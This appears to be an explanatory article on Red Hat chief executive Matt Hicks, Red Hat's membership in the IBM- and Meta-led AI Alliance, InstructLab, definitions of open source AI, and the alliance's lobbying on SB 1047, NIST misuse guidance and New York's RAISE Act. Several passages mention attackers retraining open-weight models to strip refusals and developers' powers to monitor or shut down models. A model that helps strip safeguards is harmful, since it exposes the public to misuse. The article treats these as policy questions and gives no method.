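# Matt Hicks and Red Hat's membership in the AI Alliance

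## The launch of the AI Alliance in December 2023

The AI Alliance is a group of companies, universities and public bodies that promotes the open development of artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 founding members, including Red Hat, a software company that IBM owns. Red Hat's chief executive, Matt Hicks, endorsed the group that day. The industry then disagreed over whether developers of powerful AI models should let anyone download them, and several reporters saw the alliance as a move in that dispute.

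Hicks joined Red Hat in 2006 as a developer on its IT team. He helped build OpenShift, the company's platform for running applications across many machines, and later ran its whole product range. He became president and chief executive in July 2022 (Red Hat, *Matt Hicks, president and chief executive officer*) and still held the job in August 2026, when Millward interviewed him for *Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks* (2026). Red Hat's software is open source, which means anyone may read, change and share it. Businesses pay for its main product, the operating system Red Hat Enterprise Linux, by subscription. In July 2019, IBM announced that it had completed its purchase of Red Hat for about $34 billion (IBM, 2019). IBM kept the company as a distinct unit and promised to preserve its independence and neutrality, but Red Hat said when it appointed Hicks that he would report to IBM's chief executive, Arvind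 Krishna. So when IBM launched the AI Alliance and Red Hat joined it, an outsider could not easily tell how much of the decision was Red Hat's own.

### Open, closed and open source models

The dispute is over foundation models, which are large general models that others adapt to particular uses. Training stores what a model learns as a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and most of the argument about openness is about who gets them.

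Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise its doctors' notes. If it uses a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, it sends each note to the developer's or a partner's servers and gets a summary back. Because the developer keeps the weights, it also keeps much of the control. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a closed developer can still update the safety filters, monitor use, cut off access or shut down the whole system after release. If someone finds a way to extract dangerous answers, the developer can try to block it for every user at once.

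With an open-weight model, the hospital downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers. The notes never leave the building, and the hospital can train the model further on its own records, as far as the licence allows. The developer gives up all the powers described in the last paragraph. It can publish an improved version, but it cannot make anyone switch or recall the old one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which defines an open model as one with widely available weights, calls release "irreversible". OpenAI took the same view of the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to stop refusing harmful requests, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor withdraw access.

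*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some control remains with the websites that distribute models, which can check who is downloading, and with deployers, the organisations that put a model to use. It also describes intermediate arrangements, such as giving the weights only to approved researchers, or widening access gradually while the developer monitors use at each stage.

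"Open source AI" is the hardest of the labels to define. Under the stricter definitions, the hospital would get the weights, the training code and information about the training data. It could then examine what the model had learned from or, with enough money, train a similar one. The developer would have no more control after release than if it had released only the weights. Few models meet that standard. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), most models called open come with weights but without the training code or data.

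In 2023, Meta advertised its Llama 2 model as open source, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use it (ITPro, *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?*). Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*, quoted researchers who had called Meta's claim "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest".

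### The argument in late 2023

On 30 October 2023, five weeks before the launch, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. One section covered powerful open-weight models, which it called "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights" (Federal Register, 2023). The section did not restrict these models. It cited substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of a model's safeguards, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with recommendations.

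That left the American position on open weights undecided until the following summer, which gave anyone with a view a reason to organise. (The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that ran the consultation, eventually found too little evidence to justify restrictions. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.) Europe was closer to a decision. Negotiators on the European Union's AI Act were due to meet the day after the launch, and an exemption for some free and open source AI components was among the points still open.

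People in the field had been arguing publicly for months about whether to make AI models public. O'Brien (2023) reported the main views for the Associated Press in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had said in April that a future system might be too powerful to make public, such as an AI that had learned to start its own biological laboratory. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, worried that people could use existing models for election disinformation. On the other side, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would protect their lead.

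LeCun had also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, as had more than 1,800 people in total. The signatories acknowledged that bad actors can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary models and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. People from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and the Linux Foundation, which houses open source projects, also signed. Both organisations were on the alliance's founding list, so the alliance gave a formal structure to a group that already supported open AI.

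### Six objectives and an unfinished structure

The founding list has 57 names, counting IBM and Meta. They include chip makers (AMD, Intel, Cerebras), universities such as Yale and the University of Tokyo, public science bodies such as NASA and CERN, and start-ups such as Stability AI. Red Hat is listed separately from IBM, and Hicks supplied one of nearly fifty supporting quotations.

IBM and Meta set out six objectives in the launch announcement for the AI Alliance. The first was for members to develop benchmarks and standards for evaluating AI systems, together with a catalogue of vetted tools for safety, security and trust. Two others also concerned safety. Members would write educational material on AI's benefits and risks for the public and policymakers, including material on "precision regulation", and they would run initiatives and events to encourage open development "in safe and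 beneficial ways". The other three objectives were more open foundation models, especially multilingual and scientific ones; better software for AI chips, so that more kinds of chip would be practical to use; and more AI training and research, with support for students and academics.

These were nonbinding aims for projects. A company could join without releasing any model's weights or promising to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Given Biden's order, the lack of a testing commitment looks like the larger gap. A catalogue of safety tools helps developers who already want to be careful, but it does little to stop someone who has downloaded the weights from removing the safeguards, which was the specific risk named in the order.

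Most of the organisation had yet to be set up. IBM and Meta promised member-led working groups, a governing board, and a technical oversight committee to set standards for the projects. *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023) reports that Darío Gil, who ran IBM's research division, said the details of governance were unsettled and might lead to a separate nonprofit. Sriram Raghavan, a vice president at IBM Research, told Lazzaro that members would start and run projects on their own and that others could choose to join.

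Raghavan would not say what the alliance meant by "open". He wanted a working group to decide, perhaps by defining several levels of openness. Leaving the term undefined was convenient, since it let Meta, with its restricted licence, belong to the same group as the Linux Foundation. It also meant that the public could tell very little from an organisation's membership about what it would release.

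Gil said that IBM had committed about $100 million over five years to AI research at universities. Raghavan put the members' combined research capacity in the tens of billions of dollars, but they had not pledged that sum to the alliance.

### The absent developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, were not on the list. Reporters noticed at once and mostly interpreted their absence as a division between rivals. O'Brien described two diverging camps, "the open and the closed", which disagreed about safety and about who would profit. Weiss saw an apparent attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Gil had complained to him that the year's conversation about AI had centred on a very small number of institutions, and answered "You know who" when Weiss asked which ones.

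Another possible explanation, according to ITPro, is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft saw no need for a second group. In July 2023 they had formed the Frontier Model Forum, which works on the safety of the most advanced models.

Analysts put more emphasis on the commercial motive. In Fierce Network's *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance poised to square up*, a team at New Street Research called the group "an alliance against leaders", meant to stop the strongest companies from building closed ecosystems around their products. Ritu Jyoti of the research firm IDC thought the members wanted to give customers alternatives to the leaders' chips, and ways to run AI in their own data centres as well as in the public cloud. Jyoti was not talking about Red Hat in particular, but the description closely fits its business. Red Hat sells software for running applications on customers' own machines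 and across several clouds, and customers can run open-weight models there.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said in his launch statement that Meta thought it better to develop AI openly, and that the alliance's shared tools and knowledge would help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". On that account, closed labs could also use what the alliance produced, which does not fit this picture of a bloc. Several of the objectives support his description, since a good benchmark or better chip software is as useful to a closed developer as to an open one. Meta also had its own reasons to avoid pledging to release everything. The safety framework it later adopted rules out releasing any model that the company rates as high risk, according to the summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

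IBM's representatives sounded much less relaxed. In a launch-day essay, *The future of AI is too important*, Gil (2023) cited the turmoil at OpenAI, whose board had fired and then rehired its chief executive in November, as an example of what happens when a few people steer a technology in private. He warned of "consolidated control of AI" by a handful of companies with a closed, proprietary vision. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, told O'Brien that raising fears about open source was "a classic regulatory capture approach", an attempt to shape the rules in one's own favour, and compared it to Microsoft's past resistance to open source rivals of Windows and Office.

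The view of the Alliance as a bloc therefore rests mainly on IBM executives' comments to the press and on which companies were absent. The joint announcement was milder, and SiliconANGLE's *IBM, Meta and others team up with academia and advocacy groups* (2023) observed that it avoided criticising the secrecy of labs like OpenAI. The founding members also included the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had helped to found in 2016. ITBusiness.ca found this intriguing, although the nonprofit's membership did not make those companies members of the Alliance.

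Red Hat had good reason to prefer the milder version. When IBM completed its purchase of the company, Red Hat had said it would keep building its partnerships with the big cloud providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It could easily support open development, but it had less to gain from a campaign against its own partners.

### Praise and doubt

Dylan Patel, chief analyst at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, welcomed the alliance as "a strong foot forward for the open source community". He told InfoWorld, in remarks that WRAL TechWire reprinted, that the founders, IBM and Meta, contribute heavily to open source, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft contribute far less. That record is a fair reason to believe the founders were sincere, but it doesn't show whether the alliance would lead them to contribute more than they already did.

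Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that much of what the alliance planned already existed. Developers could track a model's performance with MLPerf, a set of standard tests, and check its fairness with tools such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. He saw how IBM could gain if other members adopted its chips, cloud and software, but he was "very skeptical" about the value for everyone else. Without more of the industry's biggest companies, he said, the launch was closer to "an attention-seeking headline than anything concrete".

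MLPerf comes from MLCommons, a founding member of the alliance, which weakens Thurai's point about duplication. The alliance had brought in at least some of the people whose work it might have repeated. This does not answer his harder question of what MLCommons could now do that it could not do before. *Global AI Alliance Aims to Accelerate Responsible and Transparent AI Innovation* (Shein, 2023) gives one member's answer, from Ion Stoica, co-founder of the software company Anyscale. He hoped for open models that outsiders could inspect and certify through a public process, which proprietary models do not allow. That was a real aim, but achieving it would depend on what the working groups produced.

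Analysts at New Street recalled that earlier industry alliances, such as the Nokia-led push for open mobile network equipment, had not benefited the companies leading them. Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights and Strategy thought success would depend on how quickly the members could agree and whether they put significant money into research. He credited IBM with dedicating specific resources and said the alliance needed "some quick wins".

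## What Hicks said and what Red Hat did, 2023 to 2025

In a three-sentence statement in the AI Alliance launch announcement, Hicks said that collaboration and open innovation "have always been true catalysts for progress". He called the launch a "visionary milestone" that united companies and academics in a shared responsibility to see that people use AI responsibly and ethically. He looked forward to an open AI community that would build technology and "advocate for a future where innovation knows no bounds".

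Hicks named no risk, proposed no safeguard and did not say whether developers should keep any model closed. Other members raised risks in statements about as short, so lack of space doesn't fully explain the omission. Robert Nishihara, the chief executive of Anyscale, wrote that "we need to consider the risks", and the president of Notre Dame, John Jenkins, said that AI could undermine the common good as well as serve it. The phrase innovation without bounds is probably a flourish, though taken literally it would rule out any limit on releasing models.

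The phrase may not be Hicks's own. Steven Huels, a Red Hat executive, used it in a company blog post the same day, along with "open, healthy AI community" and a nearly identical line about AI's "transformative power". The two texts probably came from one draft, so the statement is better evidence of Red Hat's message than of Hicks's own thinking. The AI Alliance still displayed it on its home page in November 2026, but that doesn't show what he thinks now, because the page also quoted Nick Clegg of Meta and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, who have both left the jobs listed there.

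### Red Hat's two promises

Huels was more specific than Hicks. He wrote that Red Hat's open source communities, including Open Data Hub, would serve as "an integration platform for models coming through the alliance". Open Data Hub is the free project behind Red Hat's commercial AI platform, OpenShift AI. Huels also promised that OpenShift AI would be available to alliance members for this work. He gave no dates or prices, so "available" could have meant free access, or just that members could buy the software like anyone else.

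The best evidence on OpenShift AI comes from the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, a US government programme that gives researchers computing power, data and software. The AI Alliance brought in three of its members. The Mass Open Cloud, a research cloud based at Massachusetts universities, offered the computers. Red Hat offered its operating system and OpenShift AI, and IBM Research offered models and tools.

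The AI Alliance's *Our first year*, published in December 2024, described the collaboration as still at an early stage. Researchers had until October 2025 to apply. Red Hat Research's *NSF NAIRR Deep Partnership Program Projects* lists eight university projects, which were to run from December 2025 to the end of June 2026. One team planned tools for examining the inner workings of models that handle more than text. Another wanted to prevent AI agents' mistakes from leaving a shared system broken.

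Red Hat's software therefore reached researchers through the alliance, but this only partly matches what Huels promised. Five of the eight projects are at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the University of Illinois, which are founding members. But the offer was open to all NAIRR researchers, and teams from the universities of Georgia and Chicago, which are not on the founding list, also got in. The Mass Open Cloud also had a relationship with Red Hat independent of the alliance. Dempsey (2024), who directs Red Hat's research in the United States, wrote that the cloud launched in 2014, and it was already offering OpenShift AI when she wrote. Some of these researchers might well have used the software there anyway.

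There is less evidence about Open Data Hub. *Our first year* names many other members' tools but not this one, though a review of highlights could easily leave out integration work. The review does name Red Hat as a participant in working groups on safety, applications and education. The safety group alone had more than 230 participants from over 40 organisations, and the alliance did not say what each had contributed. Membership did not oblige Red Hat to contribute anything in particular. In slides for a NASA workshop in March 2024, the AI Alliance (2024) said that organisations would choose projects "based solely on their interest and priorities".

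### Hicks's case for open AI

Hicks argued for open AI at much greater length in May 2024, at Red Hat Summit, the company's annual conference. CRN's *Red Hat CEO Hicks* (2024) includes long extracts from his keynote, and he gave some of the background in a Red Hat blog post.

Hicks began with a manager who wishes for dozens of copies of the company's expert on one part of the business. If the expert could teach a model, everyone could use that knowledge. Hicks thought open source made this practical. He said that capabilities that had needed exotic hardware a year earlier could run on a laptop, and that people were spending a few thousand dollars to replicate training techniques that had cost hundreds of millions. He credited open source and academia, because researchers had begun to publish working software with their papers. He predicted that no single vendor would build AI, that it would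 not revolve around "a single monolithic model", and that it would be "based on open source".

*LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024) explains that most of the cost of training a language model comes from pre-training, when it learns to predict text from trillions of words and word fragments over months. The later stages, which teach it to follow instructions, are a small fraction of the work. So a company can adapt a model for a few thousand dollars only if somebody else has paid for the pre-training and released the weights. Hicks acknowledged this reliance on others, calling Meta's release of Llama "a tectonic shift" and praising the French developer Mistral for a licence that allowed unhindered use. But his forecast depended on a few well-funded developers continuing to give their weights away, and in the post and the extracts he gave no reason to expect that they would.

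Hicks did not discuss misuse or mention the alliance in either text. Red Hat offered to indemnify its customers for using Granite, IBM's family of language models, in its new product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI.

Hicks thought open AI still lacked a way for people to contribute. A programmer who fixes a bug in Linux can send the fix to its maintainers so that everyone benefits, but someone who adapts Llama ends up with a separate version that is hard to combine with a colleague's. Red Hat and IBM released InstructLab as open source to address this, together with Granite models, around the time of the conference. Hicks said that Red Hat would add the public's contributions to a shared model "in days, not months".

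### How InstructLab works

InstructLab uses a method called LAB (Large-scale Alignment for chatBots), which Sudalairaj and colleagues developed at IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. Suppose someone wants a model to write better company-wide emails about quarterly results.

The contributor begins with the taxonomy, a tree of things a model might learn. One branch holds knowledge, such as facts from finance textbooks. Another holds foundational skills, such as arithmetic and reasoning. A third holds tasks that need both, such as writing the email, which requires understanding profit and loss, doing arithmetic and writing formally. The contributor adds a leaf to this branch with one to three examples, each pairing a request with a good response. Red Hat designed the form as a simple question-and-answer template so that people without a technical background could fill it in. To add knowledge,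 a contributor also attaches source documents.

A few examples are far too few to train on, so an existing model, called the teacher, writes many more. In the paper the teacher was Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The teacher first writes new requests similar to the examples, then discards any that are irrelevant, potentially harmful or beyond what a language model can answer. It then writes responses and scores each pair from 1 to 3 so that weak pairs can be removed. When the goal is to add knowledge, the teacher works from the attached documents and checks its answers against them, which allows it to write about subjects its own training didn't cover.

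The method differs from earlier ones mainly in working leaf by leaf. Earlier methods gave the teacher a random mixture of examples, which Sudalairaj and colleagues argue encourages it to produce more of whatever it already produces most, so that unusual tasks drop out. The weakness of their method is that the teacher checks its own answers, so if it misunderstands a task, it may write a bad answer and then approve it.

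The last step is to train the model on the remaining data. It learns knowledge and foundational skills first, with short answers before long ones, and then the combined tasks. Models tend to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so the researchers mix earlier material back in at each stage.

They tested LAB on two open-weight models with about 1.2 million generated examples. On MT-Bench, which scores short conversations out of ten, the version built on Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.66. The best rival built on the same model, trained using OpenAI's GPT-4, scored 7.34. The version built on Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 7.23 against 7.20 for its best rival, practically a tie. It also did worse than two rivals on school mathematics problems. The researchers had used MT-Bench to choose which version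 of each model to keep, which probably inflated their scores a little. These were still good results in early 2024 for a method that needed neither GPT-4 nor large teams of human annotators, though the models are now long out of date.

The "alignment" in LAB's name mostly means teaching a model to follow instructions and perform tasks. Red Hat defined the word more broadly for developers, as making answers accurate, unbiased and consistent with the values and goals of a model's users and creators. The method's filters remove harmful material from the training data, but none of the six benchmarks in the paper measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

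### What became of InstructLab

InstructLab's organisers describe it as an initiative led by Red Hat and IBM, and there is little sign that it was ever an AI Alliance project. When the alliance invited researchers to apply to the NAIRR programme in September 2025, it offered InstructLab as part of IBM Research's toolkit. The alliance did not mention InstructLab in its first-year review or include it in *Models*, a list that includes two other members' training tools as well as models. That does not rule out a looser affiliation, but it would be wrong to count InstructLab as something the alliance produced.

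On 2 September 2025, InstructLab's organisers announced that they would split the project into separate components, mainly as a toolkit for developers who tune models. Data generation and training have moved to code repositories belonging to a Red Hat team. Five of InstructLab's six most popular GitHub repositories are now archived, so people can read them but no longer change them. The sixth, the training library, remains open.

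The archived repositories include the public taxonomy. It had attracted some interest, since users had made about 1,300 copies of it, normally the first step in proposing a change. Companies can still use the techniques on their own data, but strangers have lost the channel for improving a shared model together, which Hicks had presented as the missing link in open AI.

### What counts as open source AI

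Hicks said in 2024 that Red Hat and IBM were going further than Meta and Mistral by opening Granite's "weights and data sources" as well as its licence. In a Red Hat post for the same conference, Ashesh Badani, the company's chief product officer, similarly counted transparent training data among the principles of open source, and wrote that companies need to know what a model was trained on before they adapt it.

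Chris Wright, the chief technology officer, set a lower standard in early 2025. Red Hat's *Open source AI* gave the minimum as weights under an open source licence, combined with open source software components, and did not require training data. Wright argued that source code matters in ordinary software because it is the form programmers prefer to modify. Training data does not play this role for a model, in his view, because there is far too much of it and the connection between any one item and the model's behaviour is tenuous. Most people who improve a model need its weights because they do so by adjusting them.

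Wright said he was not attempting a formal definition like the one from the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software. The group had released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in late 2024. According to the group's *2024 end-of-year review* (2024), the definition is based on the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system. It is one of the stricter definitions, covering training code and information about the data, though not always the data itself. Wright's minimum lets people use, modify and share a model but gives them much less to study.

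In *What should open source AI mean?* (Brooks, Craven and colleagues, 2025), a collection of short essays, people at Red Hat disagreed about how much that matters. Erik Erlandson, who works in Wright's own office, wrote that open weights "don't fully capture the open values of transparency or reproducibility". He wanted everyone to be able to check training data for problems of bias, safety and fairness. Jason Brooks, from Red Hat's open source programme office, replied in effect that the comparison with software does not hold, because anyone with a laptop can rebuild the core of Linux from its source code, but only a very large organisation could retrain a language model from its data. He wrote that small groups can still modify a finished model and audit it by running it.

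Brooks is right about modification but less convincing about audits, because running a model only shows how it responds to the questions an auditor thinks to ask. An auditor who wants to know whether it learned from private medical records would do much better to look at the data, which doesn't require retraining. Walter Scheirer of Notre Dame suggested a compromise in the same collection, in which a local group adapting a chatbot may need only the weights, while researchers studying exactly how a model works also need the data. His advice about what to release is sensible, but it doesn't settle which releases deserve the label.

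Wright's comments on DeepSeek show the difficulty. The Chinese developer attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a powerful model that it released with open weights. Wright took the disruption as support for Red Hat's view that the future lay in smaller, open models that companies could customise. He also complained that the licence did not make clear how DeepSeek had produced the model, and said this reinforced the need for transparency. But a developer could meet his minimum without explaining how it produced a model. Wright was not contradicting himself, because he called the minimum a starting point and urged the industry to go further.

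The test suited Red Hat, which was selling a product built around Granite and could call the model open source without publishing all the training data. Wright's test still excluded Llama 2 because of its restricted licence. The alliance was vaguer. Its March 2024 slides list four elements of openness for models and tools (data processing pipelines, weights, surrounding tools and best practices) but do not specify how many of these a developer must release.

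### Who runs the alliance

IBM and Meta had left the alliance's governance unsettled at the launch. On 20 June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two nonprofits. One is a research and education lab under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code, which covers charities. The other is a technology and advocacy association under section 501(c)(6), which covers trade associations. The alliance had more than 180 member organisations by then.

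Anthony Annunziata of IBM became co-chair of both boards, and the other co-chair's seat on each was reserved for Meta. The lab's board also had members from Common Crawl, MLCommons and the data company BrightQuery, and a seat for ETH Zurich. Aitomatic and ServiceNow filled the remaining seats on the association's board. Nobody on either board came from Red Hat. A steering committee with representatives of 20 member organisations continued to oversee projects, but the alliance's announcement did not name the organisations, so it is unclear whether Red Hat was one of them.

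Meta was slow to fill its seats, if it ever did. In April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still had "To be announced" beside Meta's name on both boards, and by June the alliance no longer listed the seats. Yann LeCun, who had already left Meta, became the alliance's chief science advisor in April and later joined the lab's board. In August, Annunziata was chairman of the lab and the only person the alliance listed on the association's board. By late November the alliance no longer listed him. It named five people on the lab's board, none of them from IBM, Meta or Red Hat, and nobody on the association's. IBM remained involved through the alliance's lead for Europe, who works at its Zurich laboratory.

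The alliance had called the lab a registered 501(c)(3) in June 2025, but according to a notice on the alliance's *Blogs* page in November 2026, the lab's application for tax-exempt status was still pending.

The association matters more for the alliance's politics because its members, who pay fees, shape the alliance's policy positions. They also automatically belong to the wider community. The alliance does not say that community members automatically belong to the association, so Red Hat's founding membership does not show that it has a say in those positions.

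## The alliance's case for open models in law and policy, 2024 to 2025

The AI Alliance argued about AI safety law before it had an association for that purpose. In May 2024 it criticised SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take steps to prevent catastrophes. It commented on draft federal guidance that September and opposed a New York bill in June 2025. Each time, it argued that the rules would most burden developers who publish their models' weights.

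### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed in late August, covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of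 up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and more for later violations.

In a statement supporting a veto, the AI Alliance said the bill put "undue burdens" on open source development. It predicted that start-ups would lose access to advanced models and rely more on proprietary ones. The alliance had also argued that the bill would penalise companies for opening their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

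State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had already amended it to answer this kind of criticism. In MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), he said that developers would have to shut down only models in their possession, and would not be responsible for an open model that someone else had turned into an effectively different one. The final text did limit the shutdown duty to models the developer controls, and it treated anyone who spent more than $10 million and used a large amount of computing power to retrain a covered model as the developer of a new one.

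Testing was a harder problem for open models because the safety plan had to assess the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. A closed developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon could point to the filters between the model and the public, but an open-weight developer with the same model could not rely on those filters and might have had to keep the weights private. So the alliance was right that the bill burdened open models more, but most of the extra burden fell on models that would be dangerous without their safeguards. Other open models mainly faced more tests, paperwork and audits.

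Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, for reasons that overlapped only partly with the alliance's. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. He shared the alliance's worry about innovation but did not mention open source. His first objection is awkward for the alliance, since a law based on danger instead of size could cover small open models that SB 1047 did not.

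Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a state working group then studied what the rules should be. In its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, the AI Alliance asked the group to explain why the state needed additional AI regulations, given that existing laws could cover many areas. This position was more sceptical than the one it took during the veto campaign, when it said it supported "thoughtful AI regulation". Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025.

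### Opponents on both sides

When the alliance launched, an IBM executive accused companies that raised fears about open source of trying to capture the regulators. SB 1047 doesn't fit that accusation well, because most of the big closed developers opposed it. Google and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters about it, as did Meta, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) lists all three among the bill's vocal opponents.

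OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, arguing in a letter that regulation should come from the federal government and that companies would leave California if the bill passed (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision, according to the summary of his press release in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*.

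Anthropic objected to an earlier version of the bill, partly because it would have let the attorney general sue a developer for negligence before any disaster had happened. After the amendments, Anthropic told Newsom in a letter that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, though Brice reported that the company still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting requirements. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some framework for managing the most advanced systems was critical, whether or not it was this one. The other closed developers had ended up on the same side as Meta and the alliance.

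### Federal advice on open weights

While California was debating the bill, the federal government finished the study of open weights that President Biden had ordered. In July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised the government not to restrict them "at this time". The agency, which had received 332 public comments, found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to some models.

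The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, had given the agency different advice in March. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive, which is close to what the agency proposed, but also keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

The two mostly disagreed about what to do before the evidence comes in. The NTIA acknowledged that proof of danger might emerge only after someone had released a dangerous model, when nobody could feasibly reverse the release. This is the best argument for acting early. The agency's partial answer was to watch the leading closed models, because open ones were likely to match them within months or years. That would give regulators some warning, provided the closed models stayed ahead and somebody was testing them.

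The alliance cited the NTIA's finding when it commented on another federal document from the same month, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The document is also known as NIST AI 800-1, after the standards agency that housed the institute. It was draft guidance for developers and carried no penalties. Its suggestions included monitoring how people use a model and planning how to respond to misuse, for example by restricting access.

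The AI Alliance had good grounds for calling the advice "inconsistent with the very nature of open foundation models", because if a criminal gang is using a downloaded model to write malware, the developer has no logs to search or account to suspend.

The alliance made the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft sound stricter than it was. The advice on monitoring began with "where possible". For widely available weights, the institute suggested looking for other ways to spot malicious use and letting any misuse inform decisions about future releases. It also told developers to weigh benefits when they set their limits, and to compare a model's help with the other tools an attacker could use. Yet the alliance wrote that the draft "mandates" safeguards without adequately weighing benefits or considering marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do. The main difficulty for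 open models was the advice to widen access only once misuse risks were adequately managed, because publishing the weights removes several of the means of managing them.

The comment was more constructive about what open developers can do. The AI Alliance wanted the guidance to recommend that they attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, retrain them accordingly, and give deployers safety tools and instructions. It also proposed channels for reporting harmful outputs, and rewards for people who find security flaws. (The draft already recommended rewards.)

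A second draft followed in January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute had put more emphasis on marginal risk, adapted the advice for open models and added material for companies other than the original developer. These were three of the AI Alliance's main requests, and the alliance said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The alliance was probably not the only influence, because more than 70 experts had sent comments. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, which wanted to keep high-risk weights private, also welcomed changes that matched its own feedback.

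### New York's RAISE Act

The alliance's third target was New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. In a letter to legislative leaders on 10 June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) described a bill much like SB 1047. The New York bill would have applied to models above a computing threshold and required their developers to write a safety and security protocol and to assess and reduce the risks of later uses. The alliance said this made developers liable for harms they could not prevent, and called the bill a likely "de facto ban" on releasing large open source models in the state. It expected developers to respond by forbidding New York companies to use their models, which would leave those companies paying for closed models or using outdated ones.

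The campaign failed. The legislature passed the bill within days, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with legislators.

None of the alliance's three interventions can be taken as the views of Hicks or Red Hat. The AI Alliance wrote in its NIST comment that the content was "not intended to reflect the views of any particular member organization". It issued its statement on SB 1047 on behalf of "members of the AI Alliance", but only the alliance itself signed it. The letter on the RAISE Act came from the alliance's advocacy association, which Red Hat may or may not have joined.

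### Does outside scrutiny make models safer?

The AI Alliance borrowed its first general argument from open source software. It argued that because anyone can examine an open model, more people will look for its flaws and may find problems that would stay hidden in a closed one.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* points out that some research on safety and on the inner workings of models requires access to their weights. Closed developers also retire old models, which makes it hard for other researchers to repeat experiments, and their filters can block legitimate studies of harmful behaviour.

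But reading weights reveals much less than reading source code. A programmer who wants to know why an application rejects a password can find the lines that check it. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and hardly any of them mean anything on their own. The AI Alliance made this point elsewhere in its NIST comment, while explaining why developers could not yet follow some of the advice. It wrote that models learn from data and so have "no program code to define the application behavior". If a model's developers can't work out its behaviour by reading the weights, outsiders can't either, though they can run experiments that they couldn't run on a closed model.

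The comparison with software also fails after someone finds a flaw. When volunteers repair a security hole in Linux, users have good reason to install the repair because it protects them. A repair that makes a model refuse to help with cyberattacks protects other people from the user, so a user who wants to carry out an attack has no reason to install it.

### Who should prevent the harm?

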